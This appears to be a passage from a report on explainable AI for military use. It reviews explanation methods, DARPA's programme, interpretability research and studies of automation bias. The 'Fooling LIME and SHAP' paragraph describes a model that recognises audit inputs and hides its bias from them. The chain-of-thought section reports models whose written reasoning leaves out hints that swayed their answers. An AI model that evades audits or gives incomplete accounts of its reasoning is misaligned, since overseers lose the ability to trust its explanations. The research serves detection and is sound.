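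Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It also credits the final report with keeping a description of autonomous weapons, an affirmation that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. By its count, 76 states now support negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members.

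At the convention's review conference in November, where a majority was not enough, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The experts have two years to do this and can recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding treaty, and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations on an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

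## How explanation methods work and when they mislead

An army that has promised "appropriately understandable" AI still has to choose a method for explaining it, and two methods can produce different explanations of the same output. Most methods estimate which parts of the input affected the model's score, but not whether those parts should have affected it, which is usually what the officer cares about.

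### Heat maps

A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's score. The simplest kind colours the pixels with the largest gradient ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, which is how much the score *f* would change if pixel *i* became slightly brighter. Gradients can miss important pixels when a score is near its maximum. If a double fence, earth banks and guard towers have raised a building's score to 0.99, brightening part of the fence hardly changes the score, so the fence stays dark on the map.

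Integrated gradients address this problem. The software starts from a blank baseline image *b*, fades in the real image *x* and adds up the gradients on the way. In the formula that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give,

credit for pixel *i* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

The credits add up to the difference between the two images' scores, but they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a pixel that is also black in the real image gets no credit, because *xᵢ* − *bᵢ* is zero. A tunnel's black mouth would therefore get no credit, even if the model identified the site by it.

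Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Many image networks summarise a picture in smaller and smaller grids, and Grad-CAM colours the cells in the last grid that contribute to the score. Each cell often covers about 32 by 32 pixels, so the map could not separate a launcher 14 pixels wide from a truck parked beside it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that in one common network design, the map is the score spread out over the picture. With that design, the map therefore cannot provide an independent check on the score.

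### LIME, wolves and huskies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to a model's weights. It only has to run the model on altered copies of the input. For an image, it works as follows:

1. The software divides the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. It greys out a random selection of patches, runs the model and records the score, then repeats this many times.
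3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the patches still visible, using only a few patches, such as ten.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Here *f*(*z*) is the black box's score for an altered copy *z*, and *g*(*z*′) is the simple model's prediction from the list of visible patches, *z*′. The weight π(*z*) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The result describes the black box's behaviour only near this one image. LIME also misses anything that no patch contains, such as the overall sepia tint that makes a model classify photographs as "retro" in an example from Ribeiro and colleagues.

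The researchers tested LIME on a deliberately flawed model. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model then answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which picked out the snow, only three still trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

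A few explained alerts might likewise show an analyst that the weapons-site model had come to rely on snow. But the students in the experiment had all studied machine learning, nearly half had already suspected snow, and no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) describes the flaw as an accident in which a program learned to separate indoor photographs from outdoor ones, but in the original experiment the researchers planted it. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise a planted shortcut, but not how often LIME finds one that nobody suspects.

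Another of their experiments is better evidence because the flaw was already in the data. A model that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones was right 94% of the time on test posts from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. On new web pages, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these misleading words did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Most people recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, chose this better version after seeing explanations for a handful of documents, even though the other model had the higher test score.

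### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on them.

Suppose a model scores a site 0.1 with neither a heat signature nor a new road, 0.4 with heat alone, 0.2 with the road alone and 0.8 with both. The amount of the rise from 0.1 to 0.8 credited to heat depends on which cue is added first, so the method averages heat's contribution over every order.

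| Order | Added by heat | Added by road |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, then road | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Road, then heat | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two credits add up to the rise of 0.70. For any number of cues, the credit for cue *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *n* is the number of cues, *v*(*S*) is the score with only the cues in group *S*, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of dividing up a score satisfies three conditions at once: the credits add up to the output, a missing cue gets none, and a cue's credit never falls when a change to the model makes it contribute more.

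In the example, the analyst learns that heat raised the score more than the road did, so she might check the thermal image first. She does not learn that the cues reinforce each other. Together they add 0.3 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this surplus equally between them. A model that scored 0.55 with heat alone and 0.35 with the road alone would produce the same credits, 0.45 and 0.25. With an alert threshold of 0.5, that model would flag a hot building with no new road, but the original would not. She also can't tell from the credits whether the heat comes from a reactor or a harmless source such as a bakery.

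Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of cues grows. Twenty cues have more than a million combinations, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem belongs to a class with no known efficient general solution. SHAP therefore estimates the credits from a sample of combinations. It also has to fill in a value for each cue it removes, and it often does so as if the cues were unrelated. A large working plant nearly always has both heat and a road, but SHAP may run the model on hot plants with no road, a combination absent from the model's training data. The model's scores for these imaginary sites then affect the credits for the real one.

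### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. With an alert threshold of 0.5, the original model would have raised no alert if the site had lacked either the heat signature (a score of 0.2) or the new road (a score of 0.4). This is not apparent from the Shapley credits, because the road got the smaller credit even though the alert could not have happened without it.

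More than one counterfactual can be true of the same outcome, so somebody has to decide which one to show. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, illustrate this with a classic puzzle about flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have survived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had, but people accept only the gardener's failure as the explanation. Druce and colleagues considered automating that kind of choice an open research problem.

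Counterfactuals are harder still to produce for images. To estimate what the score would have been without the road, the software has to paint over the road's pixels, and if the result looks unnatural, the score may change for that reason instead. Druce and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second model to predict an AI's actions from things people can name, such as the position of an enemy. The resulting explanations are easy to read, but they are faithful only if the second model closely reproduces the AI's behavior.

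### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and producing the maps again. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but two sharper variants, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, gave almost the same picture when the weights were random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any trained model, so a reader would have seen the outline of a bird and found the map convincing.

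*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of a sanity check depends on the images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the check. A failure on one task is therefore a reason to test the method on the agency's own images before rejecting it.

A developer can also deliberately make a biased model's explanations look innocent, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered inputs. These often look unlike real ones, so software can recognise them and treat them differently. For example, a screening model could judge real travellers by nationality but LIME's artificial ones by travel history. An auditor who suspects this needs access to the software itself.

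Newer tests have found that heat maps can mislead even when the model was not designed to deceive. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. For some networks, a faint watermark covered part of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, which made it a useful clue. For others, it was equally common on both animals or absent. The first group relied on the watermark and performed much worse on photographs where it no longer indicated the animal, so a faithful heat map should have highlighted it mainly for those networks. All five methods tested highlighted it for every network, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area, while its usefulness during training explained at most 3%.

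A map may therefore highlight a fence only because fences have sharp edges. The study did not cover LIME or Grad-CAM, so it does not overturn the wolf experiment. But a developer who finds a suspicious feature highlighted should produce a map for a second network, trained without that feature as a clue. If the two maps look the same, the first map is not evidence that the first network relied on the feature.

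Saliency maps can suggest shortcuts that a model does not use, and they can also miss real ones. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had added to the training images, and it often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because it can only highlight what is in the picture, and the network made the mistake because the patch was missing. The researchers found the patch by tracing the error back to the training images that had influenced it most. An agency can do this only if it has kept the training data.

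Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a map can warn that a particular output is wrong. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the diseases the networks flagged were false alarms, so a warning would have been valuable. The researchers measured how closely each map concentrated on the chest and added that measure to an error detector that used the network's confidence. The results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 in the detector's score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's findings cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-focused maps cut it only to 50.3%.

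These Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomisation check, which showed that they depended on what the networks had learned, but they were not a good guide to mistakes. The researchers reduced each map to a single number, so a radiologist who studied the map itself might still have noticed something useful. Even so, the result suggests that the officer at the warehouse should see the launcher's score of 0.62 before she sees a heat map.

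Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Suppose a model scores a site at 0.9 if it has a fence, earth banks or both, and at 0.1 otherwise. For a site with both, the explanation names only the fence. The sufficiency test keeps only the named feature, and the score stays at 0.9, so the explanation passes. The comprehensiveness test removes the named feature, and the score still stays at 0.9 because of the banks, so the explanation fails. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of heat-map methods also depends heavily on what the tester substitutes for removed pixels. If a contract requires "faithful" explanations without naming a test, the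 supplier can choose one that its product passes.

Asking experts whether a map looks right does not solve the problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that when a model has learned a shortcut and the map correctly shows it, users may call the map bad because they expected something else.

Explanation methods do provide some information about a model's decisions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME and a version of SHAP on 100 decisions by a small text model. Removing the words these methods rated as important lowered the model's score more than removing random words did. Both methods also did better than a simpler one that tests one word at a time. This supports using an explanation as a lead to follow up, as with the 80 false alarms that came from recalibrated sensors, but not as confirmation that an output is correct.

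### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, planned an explainable-AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, 2021). The programme funded work on models that are easier to explain, on ways to present explanations and on the psychology of understanding them (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists six things a user needs to know: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error.

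Heat maps and Shapley values address only the first of these. Counterfactuals address the second, as did the comparison of iodine with barium in the gamma-ray detector study. A user needs test results to learn when a system succeeds or fails.

According to DARPA slides on the National Academies website, the programme's user studies had 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them supervised. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was difficult enough for an explanation to help.

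Druce and colleagues, who took part in the programme, began with software that had learned to play the video game Amidar about as well as a person. Their explanations of its moves made no sense, and for a long time they looked for a bug in the explanation method. They eventually found that the software had memorised good moves for familiar positions, so there was no general rule to explain. Its score collapsed when they removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, although neither change made the game harder. The researchers found this weakness, which its high scores had hidden, by trying to explain its moves.

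The team then asked people to defend a base in the game StarCraft II, with an AI helper they could choose to use. After studying explanations of the helper's play, people understood it better and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Although the game involved only ten soldiers against three attackers at a time, the researchers considered the AI too complex to explain during play, so people studied recordings afterwards. If military systems are also too complex to explain during use, explanations may be more useful in training than during an operation.

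### Stated reasons and causes in language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text influences the answer, because the model generates each new word from all the words before it. But the answer can also be influenced by other things in the input that the reasoning may not mention.

Researchers test for this with hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours an option other than the model's first answer. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

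The results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several such studies, including one in which Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Another study in the review found that reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only one kind of hint. An agency therefore can't rely on any single percentage to decide how far to trust written reasoning, and would have to test its own model on its own kind of work.

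*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt. For example, if the prompt says that a professor favours option C, the model might look for arguments for C and then choose C because of those arguments. The written reasoning would omit the professor's influence, but it would not be false.

In intelligence work, an incomplete explanation can do as much harm as a false one. Suppose a staff officer gives an AI assistant the warehouse file, including a note that the general believes the object is a launcher. The assistant agrees and cites the radar detection and the intercepted call. If its answer doesn't mention the note, the officer may treat it as a second opinion, even though it is partly based on the general's own view. She can check whether the note affected the answer by deleting the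 note and asking again several times, which takes a minute and requires no access to the model's weights.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to the weights can look for the causes of a language model's answer in its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from these numbers, such as whether the text is about missiles. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. People label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

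Finding a feature does not prove that the model uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of both methods. A probe may detect information in the activations that the model ignores, and a feature may help to reconstruct the activations without affecting what the model does. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which develops an alternative, but the criticism is correct. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes, a technique called steering.

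*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used steering to check SHAP's ratings of 116 such features. In one of its two set-ups, the correlation between SHAP's ratings and the size of the actual effects was 0.256, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for direction was close to zero, so SHAP's ratings did not predict whether strengthening a feature would raise or lower the output. The weights of a simple probe predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.410.

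Developers can show that a model represents a concept, and sometimes that changing that representation changes the output. This could help them find out, for instance, whether a sender's nationality affects an intelligence assistant's answers, but it is far from a complete and reliable explanation of why the assistant gave a particular answer. An agency that rents a closed model cannot run these tests itself, because they require access to the model's weights.

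### Should high-stakes decisions use interpretable models?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that trying to explain black box models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. She wants developers to build interpretable models instead.

There is a strong logical case for using a simple model instead of explaining a black box. Lundberg and Lee write that a simple model is its own best explanation. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would have to be about as complicated as the black box. One that is simple enough to read must be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which ones. A scorecard for weapons sites avoids this problem because the points an analyst reads are the points that produced the alert. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019)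 questions whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model.

The usual argument for opaque models is that images and language require them. A scorecard works well when its inputs are already meaningful, such as purchases of centrifuge parts or readings from a plant's sensors, but it cannot work directly on pixels. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability as contentious. Those who defend the idea say simpler models are less accurate, while critics say the loss seldom appears in practice.

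Concept bottleneck models are a compromise between opaque and interpretable models. A network estimates concepts that people have named, such as "double fence" and "earth banks", and a simple formula then calculates the score from those estimates. If the model detects a double fence where there is none, an analyst can see the mistake, set that estimate to zero and get a corrected score. She can check each estimate against the image, although she cannot see how the network produced it.

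Interpretable models now seem to lose little accuracy on standard tests. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the concept models were 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than black boxes. *OPAL* (2026) reports that a different interpretable design matched or beat the corresponding black box in 39 of 45 experiments and lost at most one point in the rest. Both results come from papers testing their own methods. OPAL's tests also used photographs of subjects such as birds, cars and flowers, which fill much of the picture, while a launcher 14 pixels wide may have no visible parts to name.

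The concepts may also mean less than their names suggest. The 2025 study found that a model could classify images accurately even when its "concepts" were 512 random words. Such a model would show an analyst a list of reasons unrelated to the image. In *Clarity* (2026), the most accurate models activated many concepts that did not match what people had marked in the images. An agency that buys a concept model should therefore measure the accuracy of each concept as well as that of the final answer.

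The best evidence that a language model can be made more interpretable without losing much performance comes from Madsen and colleagues. The final stage of their model, Steerling-8B, adds up contributions from labelled concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, so a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The result is impressive, but the comparison is the developer's own, and models of this size are well behind the leading commercial ones. A large conventional network still calculates the concepts, and part of each prediction bypasses the labelled concepts.

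The reply to Rudin is therefore weaker than it was in 2018, at least for images, but it still holds for the most capable language models. Agencies could sensibly require suppliers to build an interpretable version and report how much accuracy it loses. Suppose a black box finds 95 of 100 launchers in close-up drone video, and a concept model finds 93. A commander might accept two more misses to be able to see when the software has mistaken a fuel truck's hose for a launch rail. If the concept model found only 75 and raised more false alarms, the black box would probably be safer, including for the people who live near the warehouse.

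## What explanations do to human judgment

A commander who accepts two more missed launchers to get a readable model is counting on people to use the model's reasons to catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by comparing the decisions people make with and without explanations. Many studies measure trust, but more trust helps only if people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Automation bias makes people accept wrong advice, while algorithm aversion makes them reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

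Suppose an officer reviews 100 detections labelled "launcher", of which 80 are correct. Without explanations, she accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 70 right decisions. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so she makes 77 right decisions. A developer could truthfully report that explanations increased her trust and accuracy, even though they made her worse at telling correct detections from wrong ones. The gap between her acceptance rates for correct and wrong detections falls from 25 percentage points to 15, and she approves five more false targets.

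### Military users and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice that was right or wrong at random and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst.

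In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for skill, age and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, which should be roughly half of all the advice. But they counted 516 rounds for the cadets. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, the cadets would have received AI advice only about 524 times in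 total. The 45% figure is therefore doubtful, and probably includes many people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military training. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, who could have got 50% by guessing. The cadets also knew more about AI, and they took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022. The researchers acknowledge they cannot prove that training made the difference.

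Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). An army should want officers to respond to test results, but only if the results are real. In this experiment, the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so neither indicated how accurate it was.

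The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study that gave the same task to 9,000 adults. The chance of switching after the AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Switching is not always a mistake, but the pattern suggests that a little knowledge makes people more willing to defer. If the pattern also holds as one person learns, a one-day introduction to AI could make an officer more dependent on it.

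Neither of these experiments included explanations. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, is about a study of soldiers that did include them. A reader commented under the post that the soldiers did not simply approve what the software proposed, that high stakes made them more sceptical, and that their aversion shifted once the software provided explanations. This second-hand remark is weak evidence. If explanations do reduce aversion, they do so by getting people to accept more advice, and some of that additional advice may be wrong, as the officer's 100 detections show.

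Surveys of attitudes are weaker evidence than experiments. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers may help developers design something officers will agree to use, but an officer who says she would question a machine may not do so when she is tired.

### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

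Language models can give fluent reasons for any recommendation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested plain-language explanations of AI advice based on several kinds of data. The explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the overall improvement as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

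Whether this is a good trade depends on the decision. If the percentages held exactly for 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them correct, people with explanations would accept about 42 more correct recommendations and about two more wrong ones than people without them. An agency choosing which satellite images to examine would welcome that result. A commander approving strikes might not, because two more attacks on the wrong buildings could outweigh 42 more on the right ones.

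An older study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), helps to explain the pattern. In much of the earlier research, the AI was far more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that persuaded them to follow it improved their results. The researchers instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and after screening, about 100 completed the task in each condition. The workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, and earned more for correct answers.

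On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89% of the time. With the words that LIME rated most important highlighted, accuracy was 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score in any of the three tasks, and explanations written by a person did no better. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

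Giving a reason for an answer also makes a case for it. If the software marks a long object on a truck as a "launch rail", the officer starts looking for a launch rail. The object may be a fuel hose, but nothing on the screen suggests that.

Bansal and colleagues tried to correct for this with an adaptive explanation. The screen always showed evidence for the AI's answer, and when the AI was less confident, it also showed evidence for the second most likely answer. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped. But to benefit from disagreeing, they also had to find the right answer themselves, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

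### Thinking before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study an AI's explanations. Reading each one carefully takes effort, so people decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. The researchers tested a remedy called cognitive forcing, which interrupts this habit. Doctors use similar methods, such as pausing before a diagnosis or requiring themselves to rule out an alternative first.

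In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

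| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people did much worse with explained advice than with no advice. People who could have spotted the bread on the plate by themselves chose what the AI suggested. The forcing designs recovered a little less than half of that loss. They made no significant difference over all the questions, so people probably did slightly worse with them when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the advice works better than waiting for it.

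Users rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who trusted a system more, or were more eager to use it again, tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An army that chose between two displays based on soldiers' preferences could therefore pick the one that leads to more mistakes. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that forcing designs that disrupt users too much can add to their mental load and make them perform worse. For example, an officer with 40 requests in her queue could start clicking through the extra step without thinking.

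In the West Point study, the cadets had to identify the aircraft before they received any advice, which is one of the forcing designs. An officer using Maven normally first sees an object that already has a label. The estimate that cadets follow wrong advice 8% of the time may therefore be too low for officers who never form their own opinion.

### People and machines together

Governments often present a human decision-maker as a safeguard against AI errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to see whether adding a person improves decisions. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Neither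 explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

It mattered much more who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One of the studies they included shows this clearly, because it used the same design for different tasks and the AI was right 73% of the time on both of these:

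| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust their own judgment and when to defer to the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no good way to decide which of the AI's answers to reject.

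In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, such as language models. They used AI agents to find, read and code the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included a measure of the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

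This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This could happen even if the explanations didn't help people catch errors. If an AI is usually better than the person it advises, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will improve their results, even an explanation they hardly read. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the agents' work.

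Given these averages, it would be sensible to remove people from tasks that machines do more accurately, such as counting vehicles in a car park, but not from approving strikes. The experiments scored people on the same question the AI had answered, whereas an officer approving a strike has other questions to settle. She may know that families have moved into the warehouse, or that the launcher's crew is leaving under a ceasefire. The model has no information about either, so she is the better judge of these questions, even if it identifies launchers more accurately than she does.

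### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. In April, another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Patriot system classified objects automatically and its operators had to decide whether to act on the result, although it was not a modern AI model.

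In 2004 the British defence ministry published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot crew saw only an unknown object on their screen, coming towards them, and the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like theirs. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

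The inquiry found many causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, which was much broader than the threat from Iraq required, so a Tornado descending towards its airfield could meet them. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats, not false alarms. Their battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so they knew less about other aircraft in the area. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

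Automation bias explains at most part of the two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn describe them as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid and grew worse because of an organisational habit of relying on automated settings. People who believe that a missile will hit them in a minute, and have no evidence to the contrary, are not being careless when they fire. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped little unless they also had something to check.

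An explanation could have made matters worse. The screen might have shown that the object was fast, was descending towards the battery and had not answered the query. This would have been true and a faithful account of the classification, but each item would have given the crew another reason to fire. The crew needed to know that a friendly aircraft coming in to land would look the same, and that one was due.

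In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board. A navy that taught its crews to distrust their computers because of the Patriot accidents could make a disaster like this more likely.

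### From online workers to trained crews

Online workers judging beer reviews differ greatly from air-defence crews, and it is not obvious which group would rely on a machine more. Crews know their subject, and the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed either alone when the person was better than the AI. Training can also improve specific skills in serving analysts. In 2024, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues found that a brief course made US government intelligence analysts better at telling AI-generated images from real ones, although that skill is different from judging advice.

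On the other hand, the experiments made it unusually easy to stay alert. The simulated AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and the aircraft adviser was right or wrong at random. A fielded system may be right for weeks at a time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A crew that has seen 500 correct classifications has good reason to trust the next one, and will probably be less prepared for a mistake than a volunteer who has just seen three mistakes.

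Experiments also leave out most of the organisation around the decision-maker. The cadets took the test for a small course credit, finished in a median of 12 minutes, and made each decision alone. In a real unit, other people can object, but the commander may also have set a rule that everyone follows. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the people who made the procedures are at fault. An operator following those procedures could make the wrong decision without any automation bias.

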